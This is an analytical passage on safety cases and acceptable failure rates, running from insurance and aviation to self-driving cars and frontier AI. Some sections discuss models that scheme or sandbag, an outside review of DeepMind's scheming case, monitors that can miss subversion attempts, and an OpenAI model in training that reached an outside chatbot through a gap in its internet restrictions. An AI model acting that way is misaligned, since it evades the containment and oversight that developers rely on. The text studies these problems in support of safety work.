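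Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby built their method, Assurance 2.0, around the search for defeaters. It aims at "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Engineers ask what could be wrong with every step of the case. They resolve each defeater by showing that it is mistaken, changing the system, or weakening the claim. If they can't resolve one, they assess how much harm it could do, and someone with the authority to accept that doubt must do so on the record. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby insist that these are conscious judgments. They also want engineers to record resolved defeaters so that a reviewer can see what they considered.

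The insurer's engineers might find these three:

- *The test claims came from spring and summer, and winter storms bring different damage.* They test another 1,000 claims from last winter and find 9 failures. The defeater was mistaken.
- *Some underpaid claimants do not appeal.* Staff telephone 200 people who received less than they asked for and never complained, and find that the assistant underpaid 30 of them, mostly people who had written in a second language. Claim C is false as it stands. The insurer has an adjuster check every second-language settlement and rewrites the claim to cover the rest.
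- *Claimants may learn a phrase that makes the assistant pay.* Nobody can say whether this will happen. From their daily sample of 100 settlements, the engineers expect to notice within a month, after about 2,300 extra wrong settlements. The head of claims accepts this in writing.

Only the last of these is now a residual doubt. The head of claims accepted it knowing roughly how large the loss could be, which makes the acceptance meaningful. But engineers can only record the defeaters they think of, so a short list may mean that the case is sound or that they didn't search hard enough. People who have spent months building a system also find it hard to imagine how it could go wrong.

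### Putting numbers on confidence

Bishop and colleagues want experts to express their confidence in a claim as a probability, because hardly any claim about safety is certain. Suppose the insurer's engineers are 95 percent sure of claim A, 99 percent sure of B and 90 percent sure of C. Their doubts are 5, 1 and 10 percent, so the chance that at least one claim is false can't exceed the sum, 16 percent. The chance that all three are true is therefore at least 84 percent, whether or not the doubts are related. If the doubts were independent, it would be about 85 percent. Claim C has the largest doubt, so more work on it would help most.

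In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA criticized a dozen techniques of this general kind, most of which used more elaborate mathematics than the sum above. The inventors had usually offered a single worked example with a plausible answer, and had not tested their techniques in controlled experiments or against the history of real systems. When Graydon and Holloway varied the examples, they found that every technique could give implausible results. They concluded that nobody should rely on such figures to approve a critical system until the techniques have been validated.

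An overall confidence score can stay well above zero after the argument behind it has failed. Suppose the engineers use a deliberately crude method and average their confidence in the three claims, which gives about 95 percent. The telephone survey then refutes claim C, so their confidence in it drops to zero. The average is still 65 percent, but the top claim is no longer supported because it needs all three.

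Bloomfield and Rushby address this kind of problem by checking whether the argument is logically sound and whether any defeater is still open before they work out probabilities. The refuted claim C would stop the assessment before anyone calculated an average. They also deny that a single figure can express confidence in a case, and want reviewers to consider the positive support, the challenges and the residual doubts separately.

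Their answer deals with numbers that conceal a gap in the reasoning, but not with Graydon and Holloway's request for validation. Somebody still has to supply the 95, 99 and 90 percent, and there is little evidence that engineers supply such figures accurately. Still, refusing to give a number does not reduce the doubt. An insurer that publishes a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and bases its decisions on it is treating its doubt as negligible, even if nobody has written down a figure for that doubt. It seems most defensible to use these numbers to limit what people claim. For example, an engineer who admits to even 1 percent doubt, and cannot say what would happen if she were wrong, cannot justify reporting an overall failure probability of 1 in 10,000.

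### An outside review of a frontier AI case

Google DeepMind published one of the few detailed safety cases for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models, in 2025. It concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro and "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend. DeepMind did not try to show that the model had no such goals. It argued that the model could not do severe harm even if it had them:

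1. To cause severe harm, such a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled people and situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm.

DeepMind supported the first premise with other researchers' work and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on proxy tasks.

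*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of this case. Six people, including Robin Bloomfield, who also worked on Assurance 2.0, each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. Two of them then each went through one branch of the argument step by step and criticized the other's work. The team also modelled the system, traced four routes by which it could do severe harm, and wrote three "counter-cases" in which they argued that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset the tendency of people who write a safety case to look for support for it.

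The reviewers disputed DeepMind's first premise, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm and that a model under similar oversight would therefore need exceptional stealth to do so. They pointed to two failures in which nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code. Knight Capital is a weak example by the reviewers' own standard, which sets severe harm at losses above a billion dollars, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike outage meets that standard, with losses that the reviewers put at about two billion dollars in Britain alone, and is enough on its own to refute the premise.

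For the second premise, the reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the tested abilities in actual use. DeepMind had tested the language model alone, which was one of eleven components in the reviewers' account of the system, along with memory, tools and safety monitors. A model that keeps notes between sessions may learn things about its surroundings that it could not work out in a single test. DeepMind also had no proof that the model was not sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

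DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters and still expected the case to hold in the near future. Barrett and colleagues assumed that it had accepted them as residual risks, but they found no estimate of the risks' size and no reason for accepting them. They concluded that nobody can accept the residual risks while defeaters remain unmitigated. In the terms used here, an open defeater is a residual doubt. The insurer calculated that its doubt could mean 2,300 extra wrong settlements, but DeepMind did no equivalent calculation. It also set no numerical target for the risk and did not summarize what remained after its safeguards, so a reader could not tell how strong the evidence needed to be.

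DeepMind also did not analyse how much confidence its claims needed. Its abstract calls the model "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, while the top claim in its diagram is that the model "could not" cause it. The difference between these wordings is the residual doubt. The reviewers gave no figure of their own because they think assessing confidence is mainly useful once a case is logically sound and its defeaters are dealt with.

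They did try a more limited measurement, estimating how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. The two members who did this found that the exercise helped them think about the evidence, but they did not find its results useful. The team published verbal grades such as "weak" and "moderate" instead of numbers because the inputs were highly subjective and many of the tests overlapped. This gives some support to Graydon and Holloway, and it comes from a team that included someone who had proposed such measures.

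The review has limits too. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard of a deployment decision. DeepMind clarified its top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company, which may have done some of the analysis they found missing. The review is also weaker evidence for the value of Assurance 2.0 than for the faults in the case. The reviewers noticed many of their concerns on first reading, before they began the structured work, although they had just been studying the method. No other team reviewed the same case without using Assurance 2.0.

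### Known hazards and undiscovered ones

Feakins and colleagues make a more general criticism of safety cases for frontier AI. They argue that safety cases in industries such as nuclear power and aviation owe their record to particular techniques, including systematically identifying hazards and controlling risk from the first design until a system is retired. Advocates of safety cases for frontier AI cite this record, but it doesn't support cases that omit those techniques. Feakins and colleagues find that most frontier cases concentrate on the decision to deploy, and rest on testers having looked for dangerous behaviour in a finished model and not found it. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers make throughout its development, and that flight tests are only one step among many. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a form that confirms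 what its writers had already decided.

Barrett and colleagues similarly conclude in one of their counter-cases that testing the product can't justify deploying a system capable of severe harm unless there is also evidence about the organization and its processes.

Lee and colleagues question how far the established techniques apply to AI. They say traditional practice depends on precise specifications, known ways of failing and a full list of hazards before operation begins. AI developers, however, discover what a model can do after training it, and new prompts, tools or fine-tuning can change those capabilities. An organization that builds on another company's model may not even control when that model changes. This makes a complete list of hazards infeasible, so Lee and colleagues propose safety cases that testers keep revising as they discover new capabilities and failures.

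Feakins and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues that engineers should maintain a safety case throughout a system's life, and they criticize AI developers for the static documents that Lee and colleagues also find inadequate. They disagree about what a developer may conclude while the list of hazards is incomplete. The system's purpose is relevant here. The insurer can name most of the ways a settlement can go wrong, so it has little excuse for skipping the usual hazard analysis. DeepMind cannot list everything that a general-purpose model might do inside a large company, but it could still have stated which teams would use the model, what access it would have and who could stop it. None of this requires foreseeing new capabilities.

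An incomplete list also makes the expiry date important. DeepMind expected its case to cover immediate successors of the model for about four months, but didn't tie that period to anything measurable. Barrett and colleagues observe that the company would be working during those months to improve its models' situational awareness and planning, because customers want both. A better case would name the test results that would end its validity, regardless of the date.

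### A risk score of 0.18

Some safety cases reduce the remaining risk to one number and compare it with a limit. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an organization assesses a new system for process analysis. Its risk threshold is 0.25, and the system's risk score, estimated from testing and field data, is 0.18, so the system is acceptable. The example gives no unit for either figure, and the conclusion depends on what the figures measure.

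If the score of 0.18 is the probability of harm per use, an insurer with 10,000 claims a day would be accepting harm to 1,800 claimants daily, and the threshold of 0.25 would allow 2,500. If the score is the likelihood of harm multiplied by a severity rating, it could mean a 90 percent chance of something minor (0.9 × 0.2) or a 20 percent chance of something close to the worst (0.2 × 0.9). If it is an average of experts' opinions, it isn't a frequency. The threshold needs the same explanation, because a score below 0.25 is reassuring only if there is a reason for choosing 0.25.

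The number of trials matters as well. If 0.18 means 18 failures in 100 trials, the 95 percent interval used earlier runs from 11 to 27 percent, so the true rate could easily be above the threshold. With 180 failures in 1,000 trials, the score is the same but the upper end is below 21 percent. The example accepts a residual risk without considering this residual doubt. Lee and colleagues are more careful in one of their templates, which requires a failure rate to stay below the threshold within a stated confidence interval.

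In the case study by Lee and colleagues, a government pilot replaced one of two people who score bids for public contracts with a system built on GPT-4o. In a trial on 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between the reviewers averaged 2.8 percent for a person paired with the AI and 3.0 percent for two people. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new arrangement is no worse, and that the inconsistency is below the accepted limit of 5 percent. If these percentages are shares of the 200 bids, the two arrangements differ by less than half a bid, and 6 inconsistent bids out of 200 are compatible with a true rate of up to 6.4 percent, above the limit. But Lee and colleagues report that statistical tests confirmed the result, so the percentages may measure something finer, such as the average gap between two scores.

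In either case, inconsistency is different from error, because two reviewers can agree on the same wrong score. Lee and colleagues measured inconsistency because nobody knows the correct score for a bid. That is a fair reason, but the trial therefore supports a claim about agreement, not the broader claim that the process is as safe and fair as before.

### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the company's internet restrictions, and OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, calls for "structured safety documentation" before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for its results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI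 calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI says such cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

The guidelines cover the training itself, containment and monitoring. OpenAI recommends storing records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter later. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, reports that several senior managers should review each safety case and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. Those in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this stage of training and not deployment. Leaving out deployment is a gap, but addressing safety during training partly answers the complaint that frontier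 developers begin their safety cases too late.

Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI has also installed a central system, Control Room, that can stop a model within 35 seconds. Any research task that uses a model as an agent must now have an approved safety case. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Only seven weeks had passed, so many of these cases are probably closer to the structured documentation of September than to the safety case of a reactor.

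Outside assessors may make safety cases easier to judge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations whose assessments will complement its safety cases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. One of the four, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will assess four claims: training did not encourage such subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it in internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

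The claim about internal use depends on the claim about detection, because staff can know that no model has attempted subversion only if they would have noticed an attempt. If monitors had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, three attempts would all go unnoticed one time in eight. A defeater for the detection claim would weaken both claims. Apollo plans to publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not unfavourable findings, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.

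Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed extending the idea to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. At the first level, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor what the model does. OpenAI would set the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but its chief scientist concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

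## What failure rate is acceptable

Every safety case needs a limit on the failures that remain. The insurer's managers set theirs at 2 percent of settlements, and a claimant could fairly ask why they didn't choose 5 percent or 0.1 percent. The right limit depends on how much harm a failure does, how often people are exposed to it, and what they would use without the system.

### One rate in three systems

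A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 has different consequences in different systems. A spelling checker that misjudges one word in 1,000 makes about two mistakes in a long letter, and the writer can overrule it. The claims assistant would get 10 settlements a day wrong, and claimants could appeal. In a car that brakes 50 times an hour, a brake controller that failed to respond to the pedal once in 1,000 times would fail about every 20 hours of driving, and the driver might have no time to react.

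A rough formula for the expected harm is

$$H = N \times r \times (1-c) \times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of uses, $r$ the failure rate, $c$ the share of failures that somebody corrects in time, and $s$ the average harm done by the rest. If the assistant handles 10,000 claims a day, staff correct half of its mistakes and each of the others costs a claimant £200, the harm is £1,000 a day. Adjusters who got 1.5 percent of claims wrong would, on the same assumptions, cost claimants £15,000. But if pairs of adjusters already checked each other and got only 1 claim in 10,000 wrong, the harm would now be £100 a day, and the assistant would make things worse. A million cars with the faulty brake controller, each driven for an hour a day, would have 50,000 brake failures daily, and ordinary brakes hardly ever fail.

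### Integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, grades safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often they may fail (Rausand, *Reliability of Safety Systems*). It uses failures per demand for functions needed at most about once a year, and dangerous failures per hour for those in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
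|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

Brakes are used frequently, so the right-hand column applies to them. The faulty controller fails 0.05 times an hour, which is 5,000 times the maximum rate allowed at the lowest level.

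Engineers choose a level by working out how much risk the safety function has to remove. Suppose the pressure in a chemical tank would rise dangerously once in 10 years, and the company will tolerate a burst tank once in 20,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most 1 demand in 2,000, which puts it in SIL 3. Somebody has to decide the tolerable risk before this calculation, because the SIL table doesn't specify it.

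### As low as reasonably practicable

Part of the answer comes from British law. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to remove it. The employer may leave the risk in place only if these are grossly disproportionate to it. Engineers call this standard "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

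The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, gave figures for the rule in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally intolerable whatever the benefits. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, the employer has to keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth.

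Suppose a guard on a machine would halve a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 for each of 200 workers over 20 years. It would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths. If the firm values preventing a death at £2 million, the guard is worth £400,000. If a cost is "grossly" disproportionate when it exceeds three times the benefit, the firm must fit the guard at any price up to £1.2 million.

A machine that injures someone only once in 100,000 uses can still break this rule if a cheap change would make it safer, while a more dangerous machine can comply because nobody knows of an affordable way to improve it. The same reasoning applies to the claims assistant, although no one's life depends on it. A failure rate of 1 percent is hard to defend if most of the failures are in second-language claims and an adjuster could check those claims cheaply.

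### Rates for aircraft, rigour for software

In aviation, the more severe a failure is, the less often it is allowed to happen. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, allows failures that significantly reduce safety margins about once in 100,000 flight hours. It allows failures that could seriously injure or kill a few people once in 10 million hours, and those that would kill several, usually with the loss of the aircraft, once in a billion hours.

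The last figure applies separately to each catastrophic failure condition, of which an aircraft has many, though people often quote it as one catastrophe per billion flight hours. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, derives it in two ways. The first takes the fleet of 100 aircraft described earlier, which flies about 10 million hours in all, and assumes that each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic conditions each. If none of these 100 conditions is to occur in the fleet's lifetime, each can have a probability of only about $10^{-9}$ per hour. The second starts from the record of older aircraft, which had about one serious accident per million hours, a tenth of them due to failed systems. Dividing that tenth among 100 conditions also gives $10^{-9}$ per hour for each.

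Rushby notes that modern aircraft types have fleets of thousands. If 5,000 aircraft each flew the same hours and all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the type would have about 50 catastrophes. In practice, many conditions may be far below the limit, but meeting the limit alone ensures less safety than it seems to. The FAA also forbids any design in which a single failure leads to catastrophe, and considers a calculated probability insufficient evidence on its own.

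For software, regulators set a level of rigour instead of a probability. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), an earlier version of the guidance, explained that it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors left in a program after testing. The current version adds that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible. Under DO-178B, the 1992 guidelines that Rushby describes, developers of software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A) must meet 66 objectives for documents, reviews and tests. The number falls to 65 for Level B, 57 for Level C and 28 for Level D.

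The tolerable failure rate is a hundred times lower at Level A than at Level B, but developers do just one more task and have more of the work checked independently. Rushby calls the link between the failure rate and the required work a conundrum, and suggests that each higher level of rigour makes the program more likely to be perfect, in the sense explained earlier. This is a plausible explanation for the industry's good safety record, though he also credits its caution and its habit of investigating every accident. The method relies on tracing a full set of requirements into readable code, so developers of a learned model, who have neither, can't use it as it stands.

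### Careful and competent drivers

When people already do a task, regulators can compare a machine's performance with theirs, but they have to specify which people. Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human driving.

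A careful driver is a higher standard than the average driver, who may be tired or distracted, as Clinch and Chamberlayne observe in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport And Centre For Connected And Autonomous*. Suppose careful drivers cover 90 percent of all miles and have 1 injury crash per million miles, while drunk, exhausted or reckless drivers cover the rest and have 11. The average is then 2 per million. A self-driving car with 1.5 beats the average but has 50 percent more crashes than a careful driver.

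Ministers have not yet settled the principles. The government opened a consultation on a draft on 17 June 2026 (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). The consultation ran until 9 September, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). In late November, after MPs had debated the safety of automated vehicles, the IMI called for the rules to require competence from technicians who work on the vehicles (Salisbury, *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, 2026).

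The ten draft principles listed in the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026) describe conduct, such as anticipating hazards, adapting to the weather and staying within the limits of the design. The trade body techUK, in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026), welcomes the choice of behaviours over numerical targets but asks for more guidance on applying them. The request is reasonable, because a requirement to keep a safe distance doesn't set a limit on lapses per million miles. The Act refers only to an "acceptably safe standard" and an "acceptably low risk" of traffic offences.

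### What the crash comparisons found

The best-known comparisons come from Waymo, whose driverless taxis have covered far too few miles to establish a death rate but enough to compare more common crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) compares the taxis' record with police-reported crashes on surface streets in the cities where they operated. The taxis had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82 percent fewer that injured cyclists and 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions.

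Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, used insurance claims, which don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Waymo's taxis led to 9 property damage claims and 2 bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Using records from the insurer Swiss Re, the team calculated that human drivers would have led to 78 and 26. Because there were only 2 injury claims, the 95 percent interval for the reduction in injury claims is wide, from about 72 to 99 percent.

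Both comparisons are with human drivers in general, so they don't directly test the British standard, but the margin is wide. If careful drivers had half as many injury claims as the drivers in Swiss Re's records, they would have had 13 over this distance, and a fleet no safer than that would have about a 1 in 4,500 chance of having 2 or fewer. There are more serious doubts about who did the studies and where. Waymo employees helped write both, and the draft British principles require comparisons to represent the places and conditions where a vehicle will drive, so a record from Phoenix would not be enough for London.

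### A fixed threshold for an eye test

Medical regulators faced this question earlier. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system it allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness.

*Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System for Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care Offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 patients at 10 sites and compared the system's results with those of expert graders who had better images. The developer and the FDA set the pass marks before the trial. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system identifies, had to exceed 85 percent and was 87.2 percent. Specificity, the share of patients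 without the disease whom the system clears, had to exceed 82.5 percent and was 90.7 percent.

Separate thresholds for missed cases and false alarms are better than a single threshold because the two errors do different harm. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 have the disease, a system that just met both thresholds would miss 15 and send about 158 healthy people to a specialist. A missed patient may lose her sight, which is far worse than losing an afternoon to an unnecessary appointment. A single accuracy figure, here 83 percent, would count both errors equally.

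The trial also did not rule out a true sensitivity below the pass mark, since the 95 percent interval ran from 81.8 to 91.2 percent. This uncertainty is easier to accept because, without the system, many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and disease it would have found may go undetected.

The FDA did not turn these percentages into a general rule. It created a new category for retinal diagnostic software, in which developers must report sensitivity, specificity and other clinical results. It later cleared rival systems, including EyeArt in 2020. In 2024 it issued final guidance on plans that let developers get advance approval for specified changes to a device after launch. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate they are, but sets no minimum for all of them. This seems sensible for systems with such different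 uses, but it means each regulator has to justify its own figure.

### "It fails less than people do, so deploy it"

The crash studies invite a simple argument:

1. The system does less harm than the people who now do the task, in the same conditions.
2. When one way of doing a task does less harm than another, people should adopt it.
3. The system should therefore take over the task.

For driverless taxis in some American cities, the first premise is now credible. Most objections are to the second.

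A low average failure rate can hide a disastrous day, because every copy of a system shares the same faults. Suppose human drivers in a country have 100 crashes a day. Automated cars would have 30 on an ordinary day, but on one day in 1,000 a faulty update would cause 20,000. They would average only 50 a day, but no hospital system could cope with the bad day. Makers could send each update to 1 percent of the cars first, which would cut the 20,000 to about 200. They can also repair every copy at once, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. But gradual release doesn't help with a fault that appears only during a rare event. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped in the road in several parts of the city at the same time.

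A lower total can also hide a shift of harm from one group to another. If yearly deaths fall from 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians to 30 of each, the total drops by 40 percent, but deaths rise by 50 percent among pedestrians, who don't benefit from the cars' comfort. The sixth draft British principle forbids "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Defenders can answer that a ban on every increase would rule out almost any improvement. Airbags killed some children in the 1990s while saving many more people, and regulators had them redesigned instead of removing them. The principle allows for this objection by forbidding only "disproportionate" increases. Researchers can measure whether harm has shifted, and Waymo's figures for pedestrians and cyclists suggest that it has not in Waymo's case.

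The harm of having no individual to hold responsible is harder to put in numbers. When a driver hits someone, a court can ask what she saw and whether she was careful, and can punish her. The 2024 Act makes an authorised company answerable for how its vehicle drives and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for it. An injured cyclist may well recover money more easily from a company than from a careless student. But the company doesn't replace a person who can be ashamed of what she did, and some victims will mind that. Their complaint is a reason to make companies explain their failures in public, though it hardly justifies accepting more injuries.

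People who favour early deployment argue that waiting also does harm. Kalra and Groves (2017), in the RAND report *The Enemy of Good*, compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios, and in some it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades. The result depends on early cars improving with use and on the public tolerating their crashes, since one notorious accident could delay adoption by more years than early release gained.

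Delaying the launch of a self-driving system leads to more deaths only if the system is safer than human drivers, and nobody knows before launch whether it is. A limited release, in conditions where the comparison with human drivers holds and with figures for each group, gathers the missing evidence while providing part of the benefit. The argument against delay supports such a release, but it doesn't support moving the system from streets where it outperformed human drivers to streets where no one has compared them.

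### Catastrophic risks from frontier AI

This kind of comparison doesn't work for the worst risks from frontier AI, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, because no group of people has been doing the same job with a known rate of catastrophe. The harm would also fall largely on people who never chose to use the model, and nobody can use a limited release to measure how often it leads to an epidemic.

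*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the resulting risk. It proposes estimating the risk itself, first without AI and then with it, by multiplying the frequency of attempts by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm a success causes. If criminals attempt a type of cyberattack 50 times a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed and each success costs £10 million, the expected yearly loss is £10 million. If a model raises these figures to 60 attempts, 4 percent and £12 million, the expected loss rises to £28.8 million, and the model accounts for £18.8 million of it.

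The baseline here is a world without the model, rather than a human driver. But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that hardly any data exist on harm that AI has caused, so experts have to supply most of the inputs. The method is more convincing for cyberattacks, which happen often enough for experts to correct their estimates, than for events that have never happened.

Proposed limits tend to be incomplete. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of X amount of economic damage by more than Y percentage points, without giving values for X and Y. The paper advises companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the capability thresholds because risk is so hard to estimate. California's 2025 frontier AI law defines a catastrophe as an incident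 that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage, but it sets no maximum probability for such an incident.

Older industries have set limits on how often an accident of a given severity can be tolerated. The HSE's 2001 document suggests that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site is intolerable if the accident is expected more than once in 5,000 years. A regulator could apply that limit to a frontier model, but no developer could show from experience that the model meets it, because that would take about 15,000 years without an accident.

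The usual precedent for setting an acceptable risk of human extinction comes from the physicist Arthur Compton. According to an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance that it would destroy the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. In 2025, Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology urged AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a highly capable system.

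A three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would add little to any one person's risk of dying, and is not far above the yearly risk that the HSE finds broadly acceptable. But with 8 billion people alive, it amounts to an expected 24,000 deaths, and if it happened, no one would be left to learn from the failure. A limit based on individual risk therefore can't settle what chance of such a failure is acceptable. A company also could not easily show that it had met Compton's figure, because even a tiny chance that its calculation was wrong could exceed three in a million.

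## What developers and certifiers should state

After deciding how much failure to accept, the insurer's managers have to tell claimants, regulators and their own staff how well the assistant performs. They could publish one sentence: "Our AI settles claims with 99 percent accuracy." This would be true, since the assistant settled 990 of its 1,000 test claims correctly. But a claimant who writes in her second language couldn't tell from it how likely the assistant is to settle her claim correctly, what the insurer counted as accurate, when it ran the test, or whether the assistant has changed since.

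### A usable statement

The insurer could report the same test like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Task | Deciding what to pay on motor and household claims, before any check by staff |
| Failure | A wrong settlement. The count leaves out 5 correct payments that cited a clause missing from the policy, and 30 claims that the assistant passed to staff |
| Conditions | A random sample of 1,000 claims that arrived in September 2026, including 40 from people writing in a second language |
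| Failure rate | 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent (95 percent interval: 0.5 to 1.8 percent) |
| Groups | Second language: 8 in 40, or 20 percent (9 to 36 percent). Everyone else: 2 in 960, or 0.2 percent (0.03 to 0.75 percent) |
| Repetition | On a second run, 8 of the 10 failures recurred and 3 new ones appeared |
| Severity | 6 underpayments, the largest £900, and 4 overpayments, the largest £2,500 |
| Warning signs | The 100 claims on which the assistant reported least confidence included 2 of the 10 failures |
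| Version | Assistant 4.2, with the supplier's model and the insurer's instructions as they stood on 1 October 2026 |
| Dates | Tested on 12 October 2026. Valid until 31 March 2027 or the next change to the assistant |

Most of these rows help someone make a decision. Staff can see that rerunning a claim will rarely correct it, because most failures recur. They can also see that the assistant's confidence is not a reliable way to find failures, since checking the 100 least confident claims found only two, and checking 100 at random would find one on average. Managers can see from the wide interval for second-language claims where to test next. If they tested 500 such claims and found the same rate, the interval would shrink to about 17 to 24 percent.

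The version has to include the supplier's model because the supplier may replace that model without the insurer changing anything. A claimant needs the rate for people like her and a way to appeal, not all ten rows, and the insurer can put both in the letter with her result.

### A rate with no unit

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. The Texas Attorney General's Office said that at least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces patient data in real time. Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement describes hallucination as generative AI "creating an output that is incorrect or misleading".

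The two limits are the same number, so a hospital could not tell from them how a critical hallucination differs from a severe one. The figures also need a unit. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces said it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate counts summaries, up to 54 of those could contain a severe hallucination. If it counts statements and each summary has 20, up to 1,080 statements could.

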